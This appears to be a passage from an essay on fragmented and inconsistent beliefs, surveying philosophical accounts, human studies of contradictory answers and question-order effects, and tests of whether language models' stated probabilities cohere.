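Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the number of fragments as a fact about a person's memory. They suggest that entering a new environment creates a new memory store, even if nothing in the new store contradicts the old ones. In Aronowitz's example, someone who sees a chart of pastries in a Portuguese class may store it separately from everything else she knows about pastries.

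On the dispositional reading, a person has no second fragment until her behaviour conflicts in some way. The number of fragments then depends on how detailed we want the description to be. If Lewis points the same way on the street in sunshine and in rain, his access table doesn't need a separate row for each. If he pointed differently in the rain, an extra row might be worth having, but only if it also predicted other things he did in the rain. Elga and Rayo remain neutral on whether a person has one true access table or several that are useful for different purposes.

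A mind divided too far would be more than one mind. Egan raises the possibility of a body with one agent in charge by day and another at night, but doesn't say how much division it takes to make two agents. Lewis is clearly one person, since his two maps share nearly everything and his goals and manner are the same on the train as on the street. This suggests a rough way to tell a fragment from a persona in a language model. If a new context changes a group of the model's apparent beliefs but not its goals or manner, the change is better described as a switch between fragments. If all of these change together, it looks more like a different persona.

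### Can it be rational to be fragmented?

Egan argued in an earlier paper, *Seeing and believing* (2008), that a person isn't always better off with one consistent set of beliefs. People form some beliefs automatically, in ways that sometimes go wrong. Confining such a belief to a fragment stops it from spreading by inference and from misdirecting everything the person does.

Suppose the evidence strongly supports a claim. One person rejects it in every context, while another believes it in some contexts and suspends judgment in the rest. The second person is divided but responds better to the evidence. A third person who believed the claim in every context would do better still. The argument therefore shows only that fragmentation can be the best option available to someone with unreliable ways of forming beliefs. Someone who could give each new belief a suitably cautious credence would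 have less need to confine it to particular contexts.

Limited memory is another reason to divide beliefs. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that we can't properly judge whether people's actions are rational without a theory of how they manage their memories, including how they divide them up. A driver in Baltimore is better off not thinking about the streets of New Brunswick. This justifies keeping beliefs apart, but it doesn't justify holding beliefs that conflict.

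Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, defends some of the conflicts too. She discusses a smoker who has resolved for the fourth time to quit. Given her record, the smoker should believe she will fail, but as the person who decides whether to smoke, she may also have grounds to believe she will succeed. If she considers only her record, she may lose her sense of control, and if she ignores it, she may not take precautions. So both points of view are useful, but I'm less sure that she needs two contradictory beliefs, since she could give herself a 30% chance of success and still try hard.

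*Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai, 2025) applies fragmentation to the case of an author who stands by every sentence of her book but expects it to contain a mistake. Lai argues that if the author's beliefs formed a unified whole, she would not be justified in admitting to a mistake. But the earlier example of the 300 claims showed that coherent credences can fully justify expecting a mistake, so the preface case is weak evidence that anyone's beliefs are fragmented.

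Elga and Rayo think that rationality often requires people to follow trains of thought that bring their fragments together, but not to see every consequence of what they believe. On this view, Lewis wasn't irrational just for never having compared his two maps. Once he noticed the conflict, he had good reason to look at a printed map.

### Contradictions inherited from many authors

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson proposed that language models inherit contradictions from the many people who wrote their training texts, just as groups can produce contradictions by voting. For example, if three doctors vote on whether a drug is safe ($p$), whether it works ($q$), and whether it is safe and works ($p$ and $q$), a majority can accept $p$ and a majority can accept $q$ while a majority rejects "$p$ and $q$", even if each doctor votes consistently.

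| | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts $p$, a majority accepts $q$, and a majority rejects "$p$ and $q$". Theorists of collective choice call this a discursive dilemma.

Now suppose a model has learned from the three doctors, and its probability of answering "yes" to each question matches their share of "yes" votes. Its probabilities are then 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent because they follow from a joint distribution that gives each doctor's set of answers a weight of one third. But if we ask each question in a separate instance, the model contradicts itself every time at temperature 0, because it always gives the majority answer, and about 48% of the time at temperature 1. If the model instead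 picked one doctor at random and answered all three questions as that doctor, it would never contradict itself.

Betz and Richardson tested the proposal in two papers from 2022 and 2023. According to DebateLab's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary from their research project, the models did form their initial judgments by aggregating the views in their training texts. The resulting discursive dilemmas could explain the contradictions in the models' overall beliefs.

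They also tried to remove the contradictions by having a model write down its beliefs and what followed from them, then training it on that text. This substantially reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate all of them. The procedure loosely resembles what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgments until they fit together.

In the 2023 paper, Betz and Richardson repeated the analysis with credences and gave the models new evidence. After acquiring a new belief, a model revised its other beliefs rationally only if it trained on its own text. Egan describes a similar failure in people, who often learn something without working out what it implies for their other beliefs.

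These experiments predate Llama 3.3 70B and its contemporaries, so they may be a poor guide to how well self-revision would work now. The method is also designed to make a model's answers consistent, which doesn't ensure that they are correct. A model with the majority's opinions about the drug could become consistent by changing one of its answers to say that the drug isn't safe, that it doesn't work, or that it is both safe and effective. At most one of these revisions would make all three answers correct.

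Voting and fragmentation predict contradictions under different conditions. If a model has internally consistent fragments and the context selects one of them, its answers should be consistent as long as the context selects the same fragment. If it has instead learned the majority opinion on each question separately, it may accept $p$, accept $q$ and reject "$p$ and $q$" even when only the question changes. An experimenter could look for such contradictions by asking each question in a separate instance with the same surrounding text.

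## How contradictions are tested in people

An experimenter can put each version of a question to a fresh instance of a language model, but a person who answers both versions may remember the first and interpret the second in light of it. They may also have learned something in between. Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving each group one version. But then no individual has contradicted themselves, and a difference between the groups shows only that the version affects the answers.

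### Do whales have hair?

Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, tried to show that individual people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. They knew of no earlier systematic demonstration, though some research came close. When people are asked twice what share of the world's airports are in the United States, they often give two different answers, but these are guesses. Other researchers found that belief that Princess Diana was murdered correlates with belief that she faked her death, but almost all of that correlation comes from people who reject both theories.

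Sommer and Lombrozo set three criteria for identifying contradictory beliefs. A participant must give inconsistent answers without a chance to learn anything in between. The answers should plausibly express the participant's beliefs rather than guesses. And the participant should acknowledge the inconsistency, because otherwise they may just have understood a question differently.

They wrote sets of three questions, such as:

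1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Anyone who answers "no", "yes" and "yes" is inconsistent. In the first study, 500 American adults each answered one of four such sets of questions. Some saw the questions in this order, while others saw them in reverse and so had just thought about mammals when they reached the question about whales and hair. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo counted anyone who did so as consistent.

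In the order shown, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Participants then saw their three answers together and could revise them. Those with inconsistent answers were much more likely to make changes, and about 70% of all revisions were to an answer that caused an inconsistency. So most people who noticed a conflict seemed to want to remove it.

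Sommer and Lombrozo ran a second study to check whether people had merely reinterpreted a question. Many people agree that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks don't, and that male ducks are ducks. They probably take the first question to be about species of duck, and realise only later that it could include males. Each of 274 participants answered one ambiguous set like the duck questions and one set like the whale questions. The researchers then asked them whether the fault lay in their answers or in how they had interpreted the questions.

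| | Gave inconsistent answers | Of these, blamed their answers | Of these, blamed their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sets | 37.7% | 8% | 87% |
| Sets like the whale questions | 21.9% | 42% | 56% |

Only 8% of all participants met every criterion: they gave inconsistent answers, saw a need to revise them, and blamed the answers rather than the question. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate, but it relies on people diagnosing their own mistakes, and they could be wrong in either direction. Blaming the question is more flattering, so some of the 56% may have had a real contradiction. Someone who pictured a smooth grey whale and guessed "no" could also say later that their answer was wrong, though they had no belief about whale hair before the question.

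Sommer and Lombrozo think such contradictions need no special explanation, but consistency does. Nobody could check all their beliefs for consistency, since even 50 yes/no claims allow more than $10^{15}$ combinations of answers. People may correct only the conflicts between beliefs that come to mind together.

Sommer and Lombrozo also doubt that separate stores in memory explain the results. They argue that all three whale questions concern one topic and so should share a store, and that giving every sentence its own store would explain nothing. But on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, a new store can begin with a new environment, so a child who learns about mammals in class and about whales at an aquarium might store the two separately. An access table also describes the results well, if "all mammals have hair" is missing from the row for the question about whales. The experiment therefore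 counts mainly against stores sorted by topic. Sommer and Lombrozo acknowledge that most theories of fragmentation are too undeveloped to predict anything about these questions.

### When a new wording is new evidence

Opposite reactions to logically equivalent statements look like a clearer case of inconsistency. People tend to think better of an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

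Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that framing effects need not be irrational, because a speaker's choice of words can carry information beyond the words' literal meaning. In one experiment, they had people pour half the water from a full glass into an empty one, then asked for either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" glass. People chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for the half-empty one. Both descriptions were true of both glasses, but each suggested whether the glass had started full or empty.

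The same reasoning could apply to the operation. Suppose surgeons quote the survival rate 80% of the time when an operation is safer than the alternatives, and 40% of the time when it isn't. Otherwise they quote the death rate. A patient who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after hearing the survival rate, put the probability that the operation is safer at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67.$$

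After hearing the death rate, the patient should put it at 0.25. Two patients could therefore both reason well from the same statistic and reach opposite decisions. By Sommer and Lombrozo's criteria, the wording has supplied new information.

This defence works only if speakers choose their words that way. If surgeons quoted the survival rate 80% of the time for safer operations and 75% for the others, hearing it would raise the probability that the operation is a safer one only to about 0.52, which could hardly justify a large change of mind. The defence also fails if the listener knows that a coin toss decided the wording. And it doesn't justify the preference of someone who sees both descriptions, agrees that they are equivalent, and still prefers the operation under one of them.

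Even when the wording is informative, people may not be responding to the information. A patient who recoils from the word "die" could make the same choice as one who infers something from the doctor's use of it. To tell them apart, an experimenter could say that a computer had picked the wording at random, and see which patients' choices still changed with the wording.

### The honesty of Clinton and Gore

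The order of questions can change the answers too. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) discusses a Gallup poll from September 1997, in which interviewers asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half of them heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first. Among answers to the first question, 50% were "yes" for Clinton and 68% for Gore, a gap of 18 points. Among answers to the second question, the figures were 57% and 60%, a gap of 3 points.

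One ordinary explanation is that the thoughts and feelings raised by one question carry over to the next (*Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*). A respondent who has just thought about Gore might judge his running mate by a similar standard. But Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no effect of order when they asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe.

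The Clinton and Gore answers contain a less obvious pattern. The table shows Wang and Busemeyer's percentages converted back into numbers of people, leaving out those who didn't answer "yes" or "no".

| Clinton honest? | Gore honest? | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 219 | 243 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 11 |
| No | Yes | 79 | 86 |
| No | No | 129 | 92 |
| **Total** | | **447** | **432** |

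When the Gore question came first, more people trusted both men and fewer trusted neither. But the share who trusted exactly one hardly changed, from 22.1% (99 of 447) with Clinton first to 22.5% (97 of 432) with Gore first.

Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". For any two questions A and B, let $P_{AB}$ be the probability of a pair of answers when A comes first and $P_{BA}$ the probability when B comes first. If we always write the answer to A before the answer to B, then

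$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, no}) + P_{AB}(\text{no, yes}) = P_{BA}(\text{yes, no}) + P_{BA}(\text{no, yes}).$$

In other words, the order may change which answers people give, but it doesn't change how many people answer the two questions differently.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested this equality on 70 US national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each. If the equality holds, any rise in "yes, no" answers must come with an equal fall in "no, yes" answers. According to Busemeyer and Wang (2015), the correlation between the two changes was −0.82.

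That correlation shows that the changes tend to go in opposite directions, but not that they are equal in size. A single poll is also a weak test, since with about 440 people in each group it would often miss a true difference of four or five percentage points. Combining the surveys gives stronger evidence. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, analysed 73 pairs of questions, including those from the national surveys, and found no significant overall departure from the equality across 72 of them.

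The remaining pair asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. With Rose first, 34% of people gave different answers for the two players, and 19% did with Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer say their theory predicts this failure because the interviewer described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, so the second answer could depend on the new information as well as on the first question. This exception is reasonable, but Wang and Busemeyer explained it after the poll's results were public.

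### The quantum model

Wang and Busemeyer derive the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory. They borrow only the theory's rules for calculating probabilities and are not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer.

Quantum models of question order represent a person's state of opinion as an arrow of length 1. "Yes" and "no" to the Clinton question are two directions at right angles. "Yes" and "no" to the Gore question are also at right angles, but that pair is rotated relative to the first. The probability of an answer is the square of the arrow's length along that answer's direction. After the person answers, the arrow points in the direction of the answer given.

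In their example, the arrow has a length of 0.837 along "yes" for Clinton and 0.979 along "yes" for Gore, which gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.96. The "yes" and "no" directions for Clinton are 45 degrees from those for Gore. After any answer about Gore, the arrow is therefore midway between "yes" and "no" for Clinton, and the probability of "yes" for Clinton is 0.5. The same applies to Gore after an answer about Clinton, so the gap between the two men disappears when their questions come second.

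If people's opinions work like this, a person may have no definite view of Gore until someone asks, and forming one may unsettle their view of Clinton. A reversed answer would then not be evidence of two conflicting beliefs, because the person never held both at once.

In this flat version, the angle $\theta$ between the two "yes" directions is the same as the angle between the two "no" directions. The probability of repeating the first answer is $\cos^2\theta$ whichever question comes first, so the equality holds. However, the flat version doesn't fit the Gallup data. It requires repetition to be equally common after "yes" and after "no", but when the Clinton question came first, 92% of those who trusted Clinton also trusted Gore, while only 62% of those who distrusted Clinton distrusted Gore.

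Wang and Busemeyer's theory allows any number of dimensions, and the equality still holds. Let $P$ be the operation that keeps the part of the arrow belonging to "yes" for A, and $Q$ the same for B. If $I$ leaves the arrow unchanged, then $I-P$ and $I-Q$ keep the parts belonging to "no". With A first, the probability of giving the same answer twice depends on the starting arrow only through the combination

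$$PQP + (I-P)(I-Q)(I-P) = I - P - Q + PQ + QP.$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so asking B first gives the same probability. This prediction has no adjustable parameters, which makes it unusually strict for psychology.

### Explaining the same pattern without quantum theory

Wang and Busemeyer point out that standard models based on ordinary probability don't generally predict the equality. But *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposes a class of ordinary-probability models that do, called repeat-choice models.

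A simple case shows how repetition could produce the equality. Suppose 30% of people repeat their first answer. The rest ignore the order, and 30% of them answer the two questions differently. Then 21% of everyone (0.7 × 0.3) will give different answers, whichever question comes first. The "yes" rate for the second question will also move towards the rate for the first, as it did for Clinton and Gore. But this version can't explain every order effect. When Gallup asked about the honesty of Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between their "yes" rates was wider when each was asked about second than when each was asked about first.

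*Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible model in which everyone starts with a definite belief about both questions. After answering one question, some people change their other belief to match, some change it to differ, and the rest leave it alone. People who always make the beliefs match give matching answers in either order, people who always make them differ give different answers in either order, and everyone else gives the answers they started with. The number of people who give different answers therefore can't depend on the order of the questions.

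People's answers can still depend on which question comes first. Someone who trusts Gore but not Clinton, and who makes the second belief match the first, will say "no" twice if the Clinton question comes first and "yes" twice if the Gore question does. The model uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, but it works without undecided opinions. The equality is therefore poor evidence that people lack definite beliefs before a pollster asks.

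Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, defend a version of the view that people have coherent credences and express them noisily. Two groups of people estimated the chances of different kinds of weather. For any two events, $P(A) + P(B)$ should equal $P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$, and in these groups the two sums differed on average by 0.00 and 0.03. But $P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B)$, which should equal $P(A)$, exceeded it by 0.25 and 0.28.

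In Costello and Watts's model, random error draws every estimate towards 0.5, which amounts to scaling down the true probability and adding a constant. In the first comparison, each side has two constants, which cancel. In the second, one side has two and the other has one, so one remains. Costello and Watts argue that the quantum model can't reproduce this pattern. They also say that their model can explain the QQ equality if the first question primes the answer to the second. Coherent credences combined with random error can thus produce systematic violations of the rules of probability.

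Asking the first question again could help distinguish between these models. In Wang and Busemeyer's 45-degree example, someone who calls Clinton honest and then answers the Gore question has only an even chance of calling Clinton honest a second time. Busemeyer and colleagues report that some people change their answer when a question is repeated, while others give the same one. The standard quantum model can't combine order effects with answers that always repeat, as *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* also points out. The model with definite beliefs has difficulty explaining why some people change their answer, since under that model everyone repeats their first one.

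Busemeyer fixes the quantum model by adding a memory of earlier answers. In the revised model, some people recall what they said, while others judge afresh. This fits both behaviours, but it means that a repeated answer is poor evidence of a stable belief, because the person may only be remembering it.

### What direct influence can't explain

The QQ equality concerns one pattern in the answers. Dzhafarov's test is more general, since it checks whether any joint distribution could produce the answers once we allow for direct influence between the questions. For two questions asked in two orders, the test reduces to a simple condition.

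Imagine listing the answers each person would give in both orders. Anyone who gives matching answers in one order and different answers in the other must change at least one answer. So if $d_{AB}$ and $d_{BA}$ are the shares of people who give different answers in the two orders, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the changes in the "yes" rates for A and B, a joint distribution with no unnecessary changes exists only if

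$$|d_{AB} - d_{BA}| \le s_A + s_B.$$

For Clinton and Gore, the left side is about 0.3 percentage points and the right side is 14.8. The Rose and Jackson questions also pass, with 15.1 points on the left and 25.0 on the right, although they violate the QQ equality. Any pair of questions that obeys the equality passes, because its left side is zero. An ordinary joint distribution can therefore describe any data that satisfy the QQ equality, which Wang and colleagues present as a sign of the "quantum nature" of human judgment.

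Of the 73 pairs that Dzhafarov and colleagues examined, 67 passed. Five of the others were within the range of sampling error. The last was harder to attribute to chance ($p = 0.008$), but among 73 tests there is about an even chance of at least one result below 0.01. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment with Schröder's staircase, a drawing that people can see as if from above or from below. Three groups of about 50 people judged it at various angles, one group in increasing order, one in decreasing order and one in random order. These judgments also passed.

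But this test is easy to pass when order has a large effect on the individual answers. The Clinton and Gore disagreement rate could have changed by almost 15 points without a violation.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov later did report a violation, using Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. Participants chose one of two characters and one of two traits, such as "kind" and "evil", and the trait had to match the character. The choices influenced each other directly, but not enough to explain the pattern. Even so, a reader with consistent beliefs about the story would follow the instruction and choose matching pairs. Answers can therefore lack a joint distribution because of a task's rules, so such answers are not by themselves evidence of contradictory beliefs.

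### Children who vary in the same way

Most of these experiments measure how much answers vary. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright asked whether the variation itself is stable. For their study, published in 1994, observers watched 84 children at a residential summer camp for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks.

The observers recorded how the children behaved in five kinds of situation: when another child teased them, when another child approached in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. Shoda and colleagues then compared each child with the other children in the same situation. This removed the general effect of each situation, such as most children getting angrier when teased than when praised, and left an if-then pattern for each child. One child might be unusually aggressive when other children teased him, and another only when adults warned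 him, though both were equally aggressive on average.

To test whether the patterns were stable, the researchers calculated each child's pattern from one set of occasions and compared it with that child's pattern from another set. If each child had one level of aggressiveness and the rest was noise, the two patterns would have had an average correlation near zero. For verbal aggression, the average was about 0.47. With only five situations in each pattern, an individual child's correlation is very uncertain, but the average is hard to explain as noise.

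The study shows how to test whether an agent's inconsistency is systematic. An experimenter has to measure the agent's responses across a set of contexts twice and see whether it departs from its usual response in the same contexts, and in the same way, both times. However, being rude to adults and friendly to other children isn't a contradiction, and the study measured behaviour rather than belief.

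### Opinions assembled on the spot

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people's survey answers vary because they have no ready-made opinion on most political issues. In their account, people instead have a mixture of considerations that point in different directions, and they answer by averaging the ones that happen to come to mind. When people in their study described what they were thinking about, many mentioned considerations on both sides.

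Suppose a voter has ten considerations about a welfare programme, six in favour and four against. When asked whether she supports it, she thinks of three at random and answers with the majority, so she says yes two-thirds of the time. If she is asked again a month later and thinks of another random three, her two answers will conflict about 44% of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3), even though none of her considerations has changed.

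The same model can explain an order effect. If the previous question always brings one particular objection to mind, she supports the programme only if both of the other considerations are favourable, which has a probability of $(6/9) \times (5/8)$, or about 42%. The earlier question therefore lowers the probability of her support from 67% to about 42% without giving her any new information.

Zaller and Feldman's voter might therefore have a stable response profile, with a 67% chance of saying "yes" in one context and 42% in the other, even though her individual answers keep changing. The children's patterns could arise the same way if being teased reliably brings certain thoughts to mind. To tell a fixed reaction from one that depends on which thoughts come to mind each time, a researcher would have to put the same person in the same situation many times and see how much the response varies.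 This is possible with teasing at a summer camp, where the children may not be thinking about what they did last time, but much harder with a survey question, because the voter may remember her earlier answer.

Her answers also differ from those of the people who said whales have no hair. She can consistently believe that the programme helps the poor and that it costs too much. When she says "yes" in May and "no" in June, she may have no settled opinion that either answer contradicts. If an interviewer showed her both answers, she might say that neither was a mistake.

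## Whether a model's answers fit one probability distribution

A fresh instance of a language model, unlike the voter, has no earlier answer to remember, so an experimenter can ask separate instances for several related probabilities and check whether the answers fit one probability distribution. Separate instances were useless for the test with three paired questions, but they work here because stated probabilities can be inconsistent even if the model produced each one independently.

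### What each account predicts

If a model has one coherent set of credences about a case and reports them accurately, its answers to related questions should obey the rules of probability. If it reports those credences with random error, single answers will differ from them, but averaging repeated answers should usually reduce the error.

Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove a mismatch caused by fragmented beliefs. If "Will the factory close?" draws on one fragment's credences and "Is this newspaper reliable?" draws on another's, averaging a hundred answers to each question only measures the mismatch more precisely. Fragmented beliefs don't always produce a mismatch, since all the questions might draw on the same fragment.

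A little evidence suggests that the form of a question affects which mechanism a model uses to answer it. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The two mechanisms can still produce consistent answers.

If each instance is a separate believer, a mismatch is instead a disagreement between believers with the same weights and the same evidence.

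### Measuring the gap

The simplest rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Another is that a conjunction is no likelier than either of its parts, so rain and wind tomorrow can't be more probable than rain. The law of total probability is more demanding. It builds the probability of $X$ from what would follow if some other claim $Z$ were true and if it were false:

$$P(X) = P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z) + P(\text{not } Z)\,P(X \mid \text{not } Z).$$

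Suppose a model gives $X$ a probability of 0.70 when the experimenter asks directly. In separate conversations, it gives $Z$ a probability of 0.5, $X$ a probability of 0.9 if $Z$ is true, and $X$ a probability of 0.3 if $Z$ is false. The last three answers imply that $X$ has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$.

The difference between the direct answer and the parts is called the residual. In log-odds it is

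$$\log\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.85 - 0.41 = 0.44.$$

On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

The residual doesn't show which answer is wrong. The model could remove it by lowering its direct answer to 0.60, raising its probability for $Z$ to 0.67, or raising its probability for $X$ given not-$Z$ to 0.5. Changing only its probability for $X$ given $Z$ wouldn't work, because that probability would have to be 1.1.

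A model can also get small residuals trivially, by answering 0.5 to every question. Those answers obey all three rules above, and their inconsistency shows up only when there are more than two possibilities. For three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, they would sum to 1.5 rather than 1.

### A pull towards the middle

Zhu and Griffiths ran an early version of this test in 2024 on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day, and asked separately about each event and about combinations like "A and B", "A but not B" and "A or B". They added and subtracted the answers in eight ways that should each give zero.

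All four models made the same kind of error as the people who estimated the chances of different weather. The sums were near zero on average when there were as many added terms as subtracted ones, too high with one extra added term, and higher still with two.

To explain this, Zhu and Griffiths borrowed a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying credence $\theta$ but can't read it off directly. Instead she imagines $N$ cases, counts how many fit the description, and blends the count with a prior expectation centred on 0.5. Her average answer is then

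$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the prior expectation. With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$, so a credence of 0.9 comes out as 0.82 and a credence of 0.1 as 0.18. Those two answers still sum to 1. But answers for three exclusive outcomes sum to 1.1, because each one brings its own extra 0.1.

The random-error model that Costello and Watts proposed for people predicts the same pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that they can't distinguish it from the Sampler with their data. They favour the Sampler because predicting the next word can be described mathematically as inferring what lies behind the text so far. That description assumes that word order doesn't matter, which they admit may not hold for individual tokens, so their preference is based more on an analogy than on the experiment.

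The larger models were more coherent, though none was perfectly coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites other studies in which larger models broke the rules of logic and probability less often.

Both explanations help the one-belief account, because they place the error in the reports and leave the underlying credences coherent. However, a pull towards 0.5 can raise the sum for four exclusive outcomes to 2 at most, when every answer is 0.5. Kotawala (2026) describes an AI agent that split a question about the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 among four specialists. Each specialist saw only one sector (infrastructure, model labs, applications or other) and gave the probability for that sector. The answers were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50, more than a pull towards 0.5 can explain. Perhaps each specialist instead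 judged whether its sector would have a big launch, which could happen in all four.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the most detailed test of current models. The work was prompted by a proposal from the organisation LawZero for an AI system that would state probabilities, partly by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence, instead of pursuing goals. Such a system would be unreliable if its answers depended on how someone split up the question.

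Potash gave models short sets of records and asked about something that the records only hinted at. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the item lists how often each source has been right before. In separate conversations, the model has to give the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the *Vigoum Gazette* is careful, and the probability that the plant will close if the *Gazette* is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

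$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307.$$

Other items concerned faulty machines, batteries, and claims with several parts that all had to be true. Some items stated every number, while others used phrases such as "most sources are careful", which left the model to supply its own numbers. The items used invented names so that models could not answer from memory.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…", to separate noise from incoherence. If the three wordings gave residuals of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the average would be zero, so the model would be unstable but have no consistent bias on that item. Residuals of +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6 would suggest a mismatch that persists across wordings.

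An average of three noisy residuals still contains some noise, which Potash subtracts. If $\bar r_i$ is the average residual for case $i$, $n$ is the number of cases, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings, then

$$(\text{persistent residual})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

The table gives his results in log-odds. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval for the persistent residual excludes zero.

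| Model | Average residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 1,100 |

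(The columns use different kinds of average, so it makes more sense to compare models within a column than to compare the columns.)

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the probability implied by the parts by less than two percentage points on average, which is close to what the one-belief account predicts. Gemini and GLM had the same average size of gap as each other. GLM's gap mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce it, but Gemini's tended to persist. DeepSeek's answers were almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few.

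More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, although they also differ from the others in training. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, a model's answers were no more coherent with the wording that drew more reasoning than with the others.

The persistent residuals varied from item to item, and no single correction would remove them. A fixed pull towards the middle could in principle produce such variation. For example, with the rule $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$, and underlying credences in $X$ of 0.9 if $Z$ is true and 0.3 if it is false, the residual is +0.21 when the credence in $Z$ is 0.9 and −0.16 when it is 0.1. But a fixed pull should affect every kind of item, and no model's average residual exceeded 0.055 on the simpler items that stated every number. On verbally described claims with several parts,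 Gemini's average reached 0.64 and Haiku's 0.80. A defender of the Sampler could reply that a model can calculate its answers to the simpler items, so it doesn't need to sample.

Fragments fit the persistent residuals at least as well, but so does the simpler possibility that the model judges each part sensibly and fails to work out what the parts imply together. An access table can represent that failure too, so the residuals alone can't show whether the model's beliefs conflict or whether it never combined them.

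These results need replication. Potash is the only author, the average residuals come from 90 items, and the estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 57. For Claude Opus 5.5, the persistent residual could be anything from 0 to 0.14. He also ran three of the models at different reasoning settings from the rest and used only one way of asking the model to suppose that $Z$ is true.

### Which answer to trust

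In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. Potash found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer. Answers with residuals above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of answers with residuals below 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The link is still useful, since anyone can compute a residual without knowing the right answer. (For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, only six answers had residuals above 0.5, too few to say much.)

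When a model's direct answer differed greatly from the estimate based on the parts, the estimate from the parts was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, but the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku. Across all items, the parts gave the better estimate less than half the time for every model.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, found the opposite tendency in models' estimates about groups of people. They repeatedly split a population in two, asked models about each subgroup, and combined the answers into an estimate for the whole. Suppose a model's estimate of support for a policy is 60% among all adults, but 40% among men and 50% among women. The subgroup answers imply overall support of 45% if the two groups are equally large, and at most 50% whatever their sizes.

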